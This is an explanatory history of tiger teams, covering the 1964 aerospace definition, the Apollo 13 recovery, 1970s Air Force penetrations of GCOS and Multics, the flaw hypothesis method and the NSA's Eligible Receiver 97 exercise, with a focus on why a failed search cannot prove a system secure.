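# Tiger teams: expert groups that hunt for failures, from 1960s aerospace to AI testing

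## What was a tiger team in 1960s aerospace, and was the Apollo 13 team one?

A tiger team is a small group of experts assigned to find how a system can fail or how an intruder can get into it. People also use the name more loosely for any group of experts formed to solve one urgent problem. American aerospace engineers were using the name by 1964, the US Air Force used tiger teams to attack its own computers in the 1970s, and the practice has since spread to AI testing. In each setting, a team can prove that a flaw exists by finding it, but if it finds none, the search alone doesn't show whether the system is sound or the team looked in the wrong places.

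### The 1964 definition

Most later accounts of tiger teams repeat a definition from *Program Management in Design and Development*, published in 1964. The paper contains the answers that four panel members from NASA, the Air Force and industry gave to standard questions about managing development programmes at a conference on aerospace reliability. One question asked how a programme with a compressed schedule could best obtain and use advances in reliability. In his answer, Walter C. Williams, an engineer at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, described a tiger team as a group of "undomesticated and uninhibited technical specialists" whose task was to "track down relentlessly every possible source of failure" in one subsystem of a spacecraft or in a simulation.

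Engineers with plenty of time can measure a part's reliability by building many copies, running them for long periods and counting the breakdowns. Engineers rushing to meet a launch date cannot do that for every part, so they have to decide where trouble is most likely and look there first. Williams proposed leaving that decision to a few well-chosen people.

Williams wanted them to have experience, which tells an engineer how similar parts have failed before, and also energy and imagination, because the failures they were looking for had not yet happened. The two odd adjectives describe the team's freedom. Its members were not to be tame employees of the department that had built the part, and they were not to hold back awkward questions out of politeness or deference to rank. They were to look for failure modes, the particular ways a part or system can fail. Williams asked them to find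 all of these, a goal no team can show it has reached, because nobody has a complete list to check against.

The case for using outsiders is that they are more likely to ask whether a specification describes the right conditions, because they did not write it and have no stake in it. Builders normally check a part against its specification, so a part that matches will pass even if the specification is wrong or leaves out a condition the part will meet in use.

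Direct evidence for this advantage is thin. *Work in Progress*, a paper on an engineering design course, describes an instructor who made two of 23 students a tiger team for the other students' projects. After some weeks, the two reported that, as near-outsiders, they had spotted assumptions that had become "baked in" to the projects. One of them also wrote of feeling useless and out of place. These are two students' accounts of their own usefulness, so they illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it.

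### Where the name came from

Williams did not coin the term. In *Tiger Team*, a short note on the phrase, Barker observes that the 1964 definition begins with a remark for readers who might not know the expression, then repeats how others had described it. Both imply that the term was already in use, and perhaps already defined. Barker also found that the phrase appears only rarely in Google's index of printed books before the 1960s, then rises sharply during that decade.

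Some accounts trace the term to the armed forces. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives the original meaning of *tiger team* as a group of paid professionals who tested security at US military sites by getting past it. They would leave a cardboard sign reading "bomb" in a critical installation, or a note inside a safe saying the codebooks had been stolen, and wait for security officers to find it the next morning. *Work in Progress* also favours a military origin but calls the matter unclear. The glossary doesn't date these stunts, so they cannot show that the military sense came before the aerospace one. In both senses, the team looks for weaknesses before an accident or an enemy exposes them.

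### The Apollo 13 recovery

The most famous team called a tiger team worked on Apollo 13, and it did a different kind of work. Apollo 13 left for the Moon on 11 April 1970, carrying James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise. Their spacecraft had three parts. The command module was the only part that could bring them back through the atmosphere. The service module behind it held the main engine, the oxygen tanks and three fuel cells, which combined oxygen with hydrogen to make electricity and water. The lunar module was a separate craft, meant to take two of the men down to the Moon and back.

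Just under 56 hours after launch, an oxygen tank in the service module burst. Two of the fuel cells stopped, and the other oxygen tank began to leak. At 57 hours 29 minutes, a controller warned that the oxygen pressure would reach the cut-off point for the last fuel cell in about 18 minutes, according to the Mission Control transcript in *Day 3, part 3* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2019). The crew had to move into the lunar module and use it as a lifeboat. The lunar module's normal start-up took several hours and filled 59 pages of checklist. Controllers picked out four of those pages and added a few instructions, and Haise had the batteries on before the last fuel cell stopped.

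*Apollo 13 Guidance, Navigation, and Control Challenges* (Goodman, 2009) lists four teams of controllers who took turns at the consoles: White under Gene Kranz, Black under Glynn Lunney, Gold under Gerald Griffin and Maroon under Milton Windler. Kranz was finishing a shift when the tank burst. He handed the room to Lunney and took the White Team off the regular rotation to work out what had happened and then plan the return. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *How Mission Control saved Apollo 13*, he put three engineers in charge of the main parts of the problem and told everyone else to do whatever the three asked. Arnie Aldrich was to build the timeline for the return, Bill Peters was responsible for the lunar module and its use as a lifeboat, and John Aaron controlled the budget for power, water and life support and could refuse other engineers' requests for electricity.

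Aaron was a natural choice. In a NASA interview, *Oral History Transcript*, Aaron (2000) says he looked after the spacecraft's "utilities", including power and life support, and names Aldrich as one of his first supervisors. According to NASA's *Houston, We've Had a Problem*, the White Team was back at the consoles 18 hours after the accident, in time for an important engine burn.

Aaron had to manage a shortage because the lunar module was designed to support two men for two days and now had to support three for about four. Oxygen was plentiful, but power and water were short. Electrical equipment gives off heat, and the lunar module got rid of heat by letting water freeze and turn to vapour in space, so turning equipment off saved both power and water. From the rate of use just after start-up, controllers estimated that the water would run out 94 hours after launch. Once the equipment had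 cooled and the crew had turned much of it off, they raised the estimate to 155 hours. That left a margin of only three hours, since the spacecraft was then on a path to come down in the Indian Ocean at 152 hours.

A second engine burn, which began about 79 and a half hours into the flight and lasted four minutes and 24 seconds, gave the crew more margin. It shortened the journey by some ten hours and moved the landing to the Pacific, where the recovery ship was waiting. The crew had to keep the guidance system running until then to make the burn accurately, with the spacecraft drawing a total of about 27 amperes. Afterwards they shut it down. Controllers had expected the current to fall to about 17 amperes, at which the batteries would have lasted until roughly 165 hours into the flight. It fell to 12, with nearly all the displays dark and the cabin cold.

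#### The entry batteries

To return safely, the crew also had to restart the command module for the descent, when it would depend on its own three batteries. Each battery had a capacity of 40 ampere-hours, and the emergency had already used about half of one. The first plan was ready 12 hours after the lunar module's start-up. It had the crew switch on the command module two hours before it reached the atmosphere, and it needed all 98 ampere-hours that remained. Reviewers objected that the crew would have to hurry and that the plan left almost no power for surprises. A longer sequence would be safer, but it needed at least 115 ampere-hours.

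The missing charge had to come from the lunar module, through the cable that linked the two craft. In Universe Today's *Even More Things That Saved Apollo 13*, engineer Gary Johnson recalls that he and Art Campos, who managed the lunar module's electrical system, had earlier written a procedure for charging the lunar module's batteries from the command module's charger. Mission Control now needed power to flow the other way. It sent up four typewritten pages of instructions, and the crew began charging about 112 hours into the mission and finished at 128 hours. This added 18 ampere-hours to the existing 98, for a total of 116, one more than the plan required.

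#### Writing and checking the restart

The White Team led the writing of the restart procedure, with help from every part of the Houston centre that normally prepared a flight. Astronauts from the backup crews ran through drafts in simulators in Houston and Florida to check that the steps were safe and practical. They also timed the steps, because the crew had to finish the procedure without starting so early that they drained the batteries. The work took about two days. Controllers read the finished plan to the crew at about 120 hours into the flight, which left them roughly a day to study it. Sky at Night Magazine reports that the plan had 39 pages and 400 steps.

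Rehearsal did not reveal a problem with the lunar module's guidance system, which gave odd attitude readings shortly before the last course correction. The crew suspected the computer and flew the manoeuvre by hand. Later analysis traced the readings to the way the procedure had started the system up. The simulators had not shown the problem because they could not be set to the same starting condition. Aaron's side of the work held up better, as planners had correctly predicted that one entry battery would run down after the main parachutes opened. The command module landed on 17 April, 142 hours and 54 minutes after launch and three and a half nautical miles from the recovery ship.

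Other groups solved other parts of the problem. Ed Smylie, chief of the centre's Crew Systems Division, led the engineers who fitted the command module's square air-cleaning canisters to the lunar module's round system, using plastic bags, a cue card and tape. Off-duty controllers and backup astronauts spent two long sessions planning a smaller course correction.

### Two kinds of team

Kranz's group, the White Team, was clearly a tiger team in the loose sense, and it came to be called one. Like the team Williams described, it had picked specialists, unusual authority and freedom from routine. But it didn't fit his definition, because his kind of team looks for failures that have not happened yet, and Kranz's team had to find a way home after one that had. Kranz's team could also tell when it had succeeded, since the capsule would either land safely or not. A team hunting for unknown failures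 gets no such signal, so it stops when the time or money runs out, without knowing what it has missed.

The training staff came nearer to the 1964 idea. In an exercise before Apollo 9, they disabled the simulated lunar module's engines and left the controllers to rescue its crew. The controllers succeeded, but the training supervisor asked why they had left the lunar module powered up when they might need its supplies later. Kranz (1999) recalls in *Oral History 3 Transcript* that the lifeboat procedures grew out of that question and were the first that Mission Control turned to on Apollo 13. Controllers still had to adapt them, because no checklist covered using the lunar module as a lifeboat for days.

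The term "tiger team" is older than Apollo 13, despite the common claim that it came from the mission. Williams's definition was in print six years before the flight. Barker quotes a more careful claim from an article on the method, that the mission made an older military term famous. That may well be right, and it would also help explain why so many people now think of a tiger team as a rescue party.

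### The fault that earlier checks had missed

The accident was a case for the older kind of team. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* traced the fire to two thermostat switches inside the oxygen tank, which were meant to cut the current to the tank's heaters at about 80°F. North American, the main contractor, specified a 28-volt supply in 1962. In 1965 it changed this to 65 volts, the supply that ground crews at the Kennedy Space Center used to pressurise the tank faster. Beech Aircraft, which made the tank, never changed the specification for the switches, which were rated for 30 volts. They could carry 65 volts while closed, but if they began to open at that voltage, an electric arc would weld them shut.

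The switches had stayed closed for years because a fairly full tank kept them cold. On 27 and 28 March 1970, the tank would not empty normally after a countdown rehearsal, probably because a loose tube inside it had shifted. The ground crew ran the heaters for about eight hours to drive the oxygen out. The switches warmed and welded shut as they started to open. Parts of the heater assembly probably reached about 1,000°F, hot enough to ruin the insulation on nearby wires. About 56 hours into the flight, those wires short-circuited and set the insulation alight. The Apollo 13 Review Board reported that when investigators repeated the draining procedure in a test, the switches overloaded and failed closed.

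NASA, North American and Beech had all reviewed the documents without noticing the mismatch. Their acceptance tests never required a switch to open at 65 volts; Beech had only cycled it in an oven to check that it opened and closed. Officials from all three also reviewed the draining procedure before the flight, but many did not know how long the heaters had been on. Engineers had also examined the service module's high-pressure oxygen system for fire hazards after the Apollo 204 fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, but they did not recognise the tank's deficiencies.

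A test that applied 65 volts to the switches and warmed them to their opening temperature would have exposed the fault, but someone first had to suspect that they would need to open at that voltage. Tanks of the same series had operated successfully in space for thousands of hours. This was no evidence that the switches could open at 65 volts, because in flight the heaters ran on 28 volts and the switches had never had to open.

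## What did the tiger teams that attacked 1970s computers find, and what could they not prove?

A computer that holds military secrets can fail by accident, as the oxygen tank on Apollo 13 did, but a user can also make it fail on purpose. By the early 1970s, the US Air Force was using small teams of experts to act as such users.

Older computers ran one job at a time. Operators could run a secret job with only cleared staff in the room, wipe the memory and then let somebody else in. Time-sharing, which manufacturers began to sell in the mid-1960s, let many people use one computer at once, so their programs and data sat side by side in the same memory. The operating system, the master program that runs all the others, now had to keep them apart, but its designers had built it to contain honest mistakes. The Air Force could avoid the risk by clearing every user for the most secret item on the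 machine, or by keeping a separate computer for each level of secrecy, but both were wasteful. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the work of a panel his consulting company assembled for the Air Force, put the extra cost at about $100 million a year, out of some $347 million spent on computing. Officers also wanted people with different clearances to share up-to-date information, which was slow with separate machines.

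### Schell's cases

Roger Schell's *Computer Security* (1979) describes only exercises in which he took part. Schell was an Air Force officer who had managed its computer security programme. His team logged in as an ordinary user with access to a small part of the information on the machine. It then attempted penetration, which means getting past a system's security controls to reach information or functions it was not authorised to use. The team needed to find only one way in, whereas Williams had asked his 1964 team to find every source of failure. In every exercise, Schell's team found serious weaknesses within a few hours or days.

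One of the attacks took almost no skill. An IBM 370 held sensitive material on how the Air Force was choosing its suppliers. People could reach it from terminals in uncontrolled areas, so its security depended on secret passwords. The team requested the password file by name, and the computer printed all the passwords and kept no record of the request.

At the Pentagon, the target was GCOS, a General Electric operating system that handled secret work. Its supporters wanted to add unguarded terminals for unclassified jobs. When someone logged in, GCOS copied part of its password list into main memory to check the password, then left the copy where a user could print it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) shows how an attacker could exploit a similar weakness in one version of GCOS. The attacker's program asked for files belonging to a user called 0, then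 1, then 2. To check whether these users existed, the system read part of its user list into memory that it shared with the attacker's program. It found no such users and reported an error, but it left that part of the list, including passwords, in the shared memory.

Some people argued that government designers, who knew more about security, would avoid such mistakes. An organisation that handled intelligence data worked hard to repair basically the same system and was confident in the result. According to Schell, the team easily got round the repairs and could also reach classified information on other computers in the network. Buyers of a major command and control system chose GCOS again and relied on a contract requiring it to be secure. The team found so many deep flaws in that version that the evaluation ended with the verdict that nobody could make it secure.

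Anderson describes one such repair, on a large system he does not name. After a successful penetration, engineers made more than 250 changes to the operating system. The changes and testing took 10 to 15 person-years over six months. A second attack then succeeded with less than one person-week of effort.

### Multics

Multics was a harder target, because its designers had made security a goal from the start. The most detailed account is Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective published with a reprint of their 1974 evaluation. The Air Force wanted to use Multics at the Pentagon and had asked Honeywell, the manufacturer, to help strengthen it. Honeywell at first declined because it thought Multics was secure enough, so the two officers set out to show that it wasn't. The work took less than half of one person's time. They tested their attacks on a Multics machine at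 an Air Force laboratory before using them on the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Schell describes one flaw in general terms. Multics checked that a user was entitled to make a request and then carried it out, but the user could change the request in between. A flaw in the 1974 evaluation fits this description. To request a service from the protected core of Multics, a program passed it a pointer to the memory it should read or write. The core followed the pointer once to check that the user had permission to write there, and again to do the work. An attacker could build a pointer that advanced a step each time the core followed it. The core then checked memory that the user had permission to change, but wrote to memory that only the core should change.

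The two accounts differ on what caused the pointer flaw. In 1979, Schell blamed a short cut that programmers had taken to make Multics faster. In the 1974 evaluation, Karger and Schell blamed an oversight by whoever wrote the check, and they connected the short cut with a different flaw. Designers had moved a highly privileged routine out of the protected core to speed up error handling, and an attacker could trick it into running other instructions with its privileges. Schell may have merged the two flaws when he retold the story. An early attempt to exploit the privileged routine crashed the system, and the maintenance staff, unaware of the attack, blamed a disk error.

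#### The trap door

Once inside, the team altered Honeywell's master copy of Multics by adding a trap door, hidden instructions that let anyone with the right password bypass the security checks, even after Honeywell had repaired the original flaw. By Schell's count, the trap door took fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. He reports that Honeywell could not find it even when the company knew that it existed and how it worked, and that Honeywell distributed it to every Multics site with its own software. Multics logged who had gained access to what, but the team edited the log to remove traces of its activity.

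The retrospective supports the main points and adds details. Karger and Schell planted the trap door on a development machine at MIT and confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. They had disarmed it, so an attacker would have had to change one instruction to make it harmful. The trap door was discovered about a year after they published the evaluation, when it produced an odd error message during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

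#### The repaired machine

Honeywell then produced a new Multics computer that corrected all the programming flaws the team had reported. The team broke into one at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, through a hole that Schell says the corrections had created. The 1974 evaluation supports the broader point that the new machine was still insecure. Its hardware blocked the old attacks, but a cursory look at its software turned up several flaws, any one of which exposed all the information in the system.

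Schell had a stake in these results because he had first proposed the security kernel, an alternative to this kind of testing, and his article urged the Air Force to revive its cancelled work on the idea. He and Karger had also helped to develop Multics at MIT, which gave them a head start. But they used no privileged accounts in their attacks there, and any user of the MIT machine could read the Multics source code. Outsiders could check few of the other cases, because managers of penetrated systems usually kept the details secret. Still, a successful penetration is hard to dispute when the team can show the owners a printout of their own passwords. Honeywell later developed stronger controls for the Air Force and made them a standard part of Multics.

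### When a team finds nothing

As of 1972, no tiger team that Anderson knew of had failed to break into a system, but he still called their value questionable. The results depended heavily on the team's quality and experience, and repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team found no flaws, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown". Schell even thought the Air Force was fortunate that its computers were so easy to break into. He saw a greater danger in the day when a team would fail and people would find it plausible to call the computer secure as a result.

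In the appendix on penetration in his second volume, Anderson lists ways to exploit an operating system and then follows one attack on GCOS from the attacker's side, to show why simple protections fail. The operators in this example had restricted users to cut-down versions of two programming languages, BASIC and FORTRAN. The attacker finds a FORTRAN command that will jump to a location given by an ordinary number, uses it to run instructions he has stored as data, and collects the passwords that GCOS leaves in memory. The appendix does not explain how to choose a team, divide up a search or decide when the team has looked hard enough, although popular histories sometimes credit Anderson with a step-by-step procedure for tiger teams.

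Trying every possible program would remove the uncertainty, but Schell pointed out that on any substantial computer this would take longer than the life of the sun. Instead, owners attacked a system, repaired the holes they found and then treated it as secure, a practice known as penetrate and patch. In Schell's experience, new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real enemy would probably bring new people. Most holes came from oversights in a difficult design, so the repairs were likely to contain oversights too. The defender also had to find every hole, because an attacker needed only one.

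Anderson estimated that repairing the known flaws in a system would cost about $500,000 and would raise the cost of breaking in from about $3,000 to $8,000. These were rough figures based on earlier penetration exercises, but moderate errors would not change the conclusion that repairs cost far more than they added to an attacker's expenses.

#### A worked illustration

Suppose a system has 20 flaws and a team has a 60% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average, the team will find 12 and miss 8. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.6 to the 20th power, or roughly one in 27,000. Even then, the system would be free of flaws only if every repair worked and created no new ones.

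Suppose eight flaws remain and the owner hires a second team. If it is equally skilled and its search is independent of the first, it should find about five of them. The chance that it misses all eight is 0.4 to the eighth power, or about 0.07%. Under those assumptions, finding none would be good evidence that the first team had left fewer than eight.

The calculation changes if both teams look in the same places. Perhaps the first team found 12 flaws because they were in parts of the system that people with its training usually examine, and the other eight were elsewhere. A second team with the same training will search the same parts, find the 12 flaws repaired and report no others, while all eight remain. It would make the same report if the unexamined parts held no flaws or 80. To judge how much to rely on the second team's result, the owner has to know where and how each team looked.

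Karger and Schell ran a program that tested the security hardware of the Multics machine at MIT once a minute, for 1,100 hours over a year. It detected no failure of a security component, which was good evidence that the parts were reliable. But while experimenting with the same program, they noticed a design flaw that made the hardware skip its access checks when instructions were arranged in a particular way, even though the parts were working as built.

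Trap doors are an especially bad case of shared blind spots. Most tiger teams looked for accidental flaws, but a trap door is planted deliberately and does nothing until someone enters the right password. Testers who don't know the password can use the system for years without noticing anything wrong. Karger and Schell therefore called penetration testing useless against trap doors. They still thought it worthwhile for finding other flaws to repair, and Karger was by then working in an IBM laboratory that did such testing.

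### The security kernel

The alternative was to build a system that experts could directly check was secure, without having to think of every attack. Anderson proposed a mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to use data. It had to be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS fell far short of this. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off.

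A security kernel is a small part of a computer system that meets these conditions. Schell explains that to justify trusting it, its designers would first write the rules about who may see what as a mathematical model and prove that no program within the model can get at forbidden information. They would then check that the kernel follows the model. If it does, mistakes and even trap doors in the rest of the software cannot expose forbidden information. The evaluator can therefore verify one small program instead of trying an almost endless list of attacks.

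The proof applies to the model, however, and someone still has to show that the working kernel matches it. A laboratory version with only about 1,000 instructions ran on a small commercial computer, the PDP-11/45, in 1974. Even for a kernel this small, showing the match relied more on careful engineering and extensive testing than on formal mathematics. A tiger team attacked the kernel and failed. Schell mentions the attack only in passing because, by his own argument, its failure could not show that the kernel was secure. Even a perfect kernel would leave some risks, and Anderson assumed that other measures would identify users correctly, protect the communication lines and deal with faulty hardware.

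The Air Force ordered an end to the programme in August 1976, before anyone had completed a full-scale prototype. By then, $8 million of work was complete and about $10 million remained. The reasons Schell lists include a shortage of money for one part of the work and a belief that industry would solve the problem by itself. Officials also wanted to see actual cases of enemy agents breaking into computers. They treated the lack of known break-ins as evidence of safety, although Schell's team had already shown that an intruder could erase the record of a break-in.

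Multics never got its kernel, but with Honeywell's stronger controls it earned a B2 rating from US government evaluators in 1985, below the top rating of A1. Other developers built kernels to the A1 standard, including one for Digital's VAX computers and a commercial one called GEMSOS, which Schell helped to design. But in 2002, Karger and Schell found that the major vendors still largely ignored the approach. Vendors said customers would not pay for such security, while customers said no mainstream product had offered it. Many organisations still decided that a system was secure enough by running quality tests and letting authorised hackers attack it.

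## How did tiger teams lead to penetration testing and red teams?

Authorised attacks like those the Air Force made in the 1970s are now usually called penetration tests or red team exercises. Penetration testing grew out of that early work on time-sharing computers. Red teams grew out of both that work and war games, in which some players play the enemy so that their own side can practise against a thinking opponent.

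*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. In the 1960s, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The paper gives no evidence that RAND took its colours from the Prussians, and red was an obvious choice for the Soviet side. These early red teams challenged plans and decisions, whereas tiger teams attacked real systems.

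The table compares typical cases, although people often use the names loosely.

| | Whose behaviour it imitates | What it attacks | Whether the defenders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger team (1970s security sense) | Any user or intruder who turns hostile | A working computer or a guarded site | Staff may find out only afterwards |
| Penetration test | An attacker with an agreed starting point, such as an ordinary account | One defined system, often a separate copy | Yes, and they often help |
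| Red team | A particular adversary, such as a hostile state | A whole organisation, including the way its people respond | Usually not |

### The flaw hypothesis method

Anderson had complained that the results of an attack depended heavily on who carried it out. Clark Weissman worked for the System Development Corporation, which tested its clients' computers. He turned the attack into a procedure that other people could learn, the flaw hypothesis method, and described it in 1973. Weissman (1995), a guideline for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, explains the method in detail.

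The team begins by listing suspected flaws. Its members study the design and the code, then meet to argue about how they would attack the system. Weissman ranks ten sources of ideas, starting with flaws already found in similar systems. Unclear designs come next, because designers who cannot explain their protection clearly have probably left holes in it. The connections between components are also promising, since often nobody is assigned to design them. Ordinary coding errors come last because they follow no pattern. The team records each suspected flaw on a separate sheet.

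The team then ranks the suspected flaws by how likely they are, how much damage they could do and how much work they would take to check, and it usually ignores the lowest-ranked ones. Testers do most of the checking by reading the code and reasoning about what it would do. They save live tests for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing, and run them on a separate copy of the system because a successful attack can crash the machine.

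When the team confirms a flaw, it looks for the same mistake elsewhere. In one IBM operating system, testers traced a simple coding error to shared code that had spread it to many places. The team also looks for flaws that become dangerous in combination. Weissman describes an attack that used three individually harmless flaws to take control of a whole machine.

In the last stage, repair, the team recommends a fix for each flaw or, where a fix is impractical, an outside safeguard. Evaluators then have to retest the system, since the repairs may have created new flaws. Course slides from UC Davis (2025) still include the method, with information gathering as a separate first step, but mark repair as a "maybe" that testers usually leave out.

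From experience with weakly protected systems, Weissman expected four people working for six months to write sheets on about 1,000 suspected flaws, check 400 of them and confirm 50 to 100. That would leave about 600 suspected flaws unchecked, as well as any flaws that nobody suspected. Weissman invented the method, and these are his own estimates of a typical yield, so they are a rough guide at best. Most tests ended when the money or staff time ran out.

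### The Michigan students

A university class gave the method a useful trial because its members had no formal experience of breaking into computers. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, published by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues in 1980, describes how a team of 12 from a graduate course attacked the operating system used for research and teaching at the University of Michigan. About 25,000 accounts had access to the Michigan Terminal System, or MTS, in a typical semester. The university's Computing Center invited the attack, supplied the code and internal documents, and sent staff to explain the system. The students mainly wanted to find out whether an ordinary user could read or change other people's files, but they also looked for ways to crash the system.

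The team spent the first few weeks learning how MTS worked. Then they chose a project manager and split into three groups, each responsible for certain components. They wrote a report on every suspected flaw, including those they failed to confirm, which left a record of where they had looked.

Early on, the students found a way to write to the system segment, a protected block of memory that held a user's identity, privileges and accounting data. When a program asked MTS to read a line from a file, it supplied a list of addresses where MTS should store the results. MTS checked that each address was in the user's own memory, but the list was in that memory too, so a result could overwrite part of it. The attack had four steps:

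1. The attacker set the address for the line number to point to another entry in the list, the one holding the address for the line's length.
2. MTS checked all the addresses and approved them.
3. MTS stored the line number, which replaced the approved address for the length with an address in the system segment.
4. MTS stored the line's length at the new address. The attacker had chosen the length to be the value they wanted to put there.

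The system approved one address and then used another, as with the pointer flaw in Multics. An attacker could turn off the protection by changing a single bit in the system segment and then take over the whole machine, which the students called a total penetration.

This discovery also led the students to give little attention to MTS's input and output code. That code was complicated and a traditional target, but an attacker could interfere with it directly only after escaping the memory protection. The students concentrated instead on other ways to reach the system segment or run their own code with the system's privileges. They achieved several total penetrations. They also found passwords in memory that every user could read, ways to get free computer time, and a rare sequence of instructions that crashed the system. None of their direct attacks on the file system succeeded.

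### A reply to the sceptics

Hebbard and colleagues accepted that no test could show that it had found all the flaws, or even a given fraction of them. They defended testing as a way to measure how much work a break-in takes, since an attacker may give up if it takes more effort than the prize is worth. Testers are also likely to find the flaws most obvious to real attackers, which are in a sense the most dangerous. Security kernels were still under development, and in the meantime the Computing Center could repair what the students found. By the time the paper appeared, the center had removed all the known flaws.

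That is a reasonable case for doing the test, but the students went further and concluded that MTS gave its users "excellent security". They were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended, so they had no sign that they were running out of flaws to find. They were also reassured that an attacker would need inside knowledge, although MTS was supposed to be secure even against users who had read all its code. They called "hole-patching" futile in the long run and suggested spending money on detecting intruders and recovering from attacks.

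Weissman replied to Schell's criticism of penetrate and patch by arguing that most human progress comes in small steps and that products improve as new versions fix old flaws. This doesn't explain why a patched system should resist the next attacker, and Weissman accepted that testing could not prove a system flawless. His better argument was that a penetration test covers things a mathematical proof leaves out, such as operators' habits and how a system is set up. For example, some manufacturers shipped systems with training accounts still in place, which gave anyone who knew of them the powers of a security officer.

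US government evaluators came to require both approaches. For a rating of B2 or higher, a manufacturer had to supply detailed evidence about the design, and the system had to undergo a penetration test. According to Weissman, the test had to find no flaws. Schell had feared that people would treat a failed attack as proof of security, but the evaluators at least had the design evidence to examine too.

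Penetration tests could also be useful without finding every flaw. Weissman mentions tests that served as "shock therapy" for managers who doubted that anyone could break in. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, Schneier (2007) argues that a test is worth paying for only if the owner intends to fix what it finds or needs a frightening report to get a bigger budget. He says everyone else can simply assume that they are vulnerable.

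### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997, a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, shocked the Pentagon's leaders in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The team played foreign enemies, as in a war game, but broke into the military's real computers, as tiger teams had done.

Declassified slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* date the exercise to 9–13 June 1997 and describe it as the first large-scale test of the Department of Defense's response to an attack on its information systems. Richelson (2013), in *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security*, says the red team had 35 people and the exercise lasted 90 days, which presumably includes preparation. The red team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which in the scenario were trying to force the United States to change its policies towards them. A blue team from several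 agencies had to recommend a response. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of slides from the same month, lists "no-notice" crisis planning among the objectives, so the exercise was meant to test people who had no time to prepare.

The exercise had three parts:

- **Power and telephones.** The team simulated attacks on electricity and emergency telephone services in nine places, including Chicago, Los Angeles and Oahu. Some later accounts say that it took control of power grids, but the Joint Chiefs' slides describe these attacks as simulations based on real weaknesses.
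- **Military computers.** These intrusions were real. The main targets included the National Military Command Center, four major commands and the Defense Logistics Agency.
- **Physical attacks.** Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, found from newly released documents that role-players had hijacked a ship at sea. The scenario also included attacks on two satellite tracking stations, in Guam and Hawaii, one of which involved hostages.

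Using commonly available hacking tools, the team entered many military computers, changed and removed data, and disrupted email and telephones. SC Media's *Book 'Dark Territory' chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems* summarises journalist Fred Kaplan's bolder account, in which the team entered the command center on the first day and the department's entire network within four days. The declassified slides support the claim of widespread intrusion, but not of entry into the entire network. Keith Abernethy, who led the team's targeting, recalled that the blue team was "on the run" by the third day and that his side had done only about 30% of what it could have.

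The exercise also exposed problems that a test of a single computer would have missed. The military detected few attacks, struggled to identify the attackers and had no organisation to coordinate its defence. In an observation report quoted in E&E News's *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, Marine Corps Major General Michael Byron noted that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country. That distinction determined whether the police or the military should respond.

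#### What changed

Repairs began quickly. By the time of the June slides, the NSA had sent about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency, and the department had scheduled technical visits to the affected commands between 23 June and 3 July. Planners also wanted to test the repairs in later exercises and to use more red teams.

The wider problems lasted longer. In February 1998, intruders entered Defense Department computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Officials worried that the attack might be linked to possible military operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced it to two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the incident, code-named Solar Sunrise, confirmed what the exercise had found about warning, detection and identifying attackers, and it was valuable evidence because it had not been staged.

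In December 1998, the department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a task force that later became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the task force, but also that Solar Sunrise helped show the old arrangements were inadequate. The exercise clearly mattered, although some of those who have done most to publicise it helped run the red team or led the new task force.

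The NSA later treated red teaming as the last of three levels of testing. *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (Defense Science Board, 2001), a white paper presenting the agency's view, describes the first level as a review of an organisation's security policies and procedures. The second is a technical evaluation that looks for every vulnerability, regardless of who might exploit it. At the third level, a red team attacks as an opposing force, sometimes without notice, and needs the Secretary of Defense's approval. The agency planned to increase its major red team exercises from four in the 2000 financial year to 14 in 2004. It was also arguing for control of all such work in the Defense Department, so it had an interest in presenting red teaming as too sensitive for most contractors.

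The two traditions had officially merged by 2003, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. The report counted attacks on computers as red teaming, alongside mock enemies in military training and devil's advocates who challenge an organisation's plans. Some red teams did not imitate an enemy. Since the early 1970s, a Navy programme had looked for any physically possible way to threaten its missile submarines, whether or not the Soviet Union was likely to think of it. This was close to the job Williams gave his tiger team in 1964.

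### Documented links and borrowed names

The link from the Air Force's tiger teams to penetration testing is well documented. Weissman advises testers to begin with published attacks on other systems, and he cites several, including Karger and Schell's evaluation of Multics. The NSA's vocabulary of red teams and opposing forces shows the influence of war games, but a link to tiger teams is harder to establish. The NSA team and the Air Force teams both broke into their own side's computers, but the declassified accounts of Eligible Receiver do not trace the NSA team back to the Air Force ones.

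In 1972, Anderson wrote about tiger teams that attacked computers. Majumdar and colleagues date the NSA's first red teams to the 1980s but mention tiger teams in their account of the 1990s, which can make tiger teams seem to have come later.

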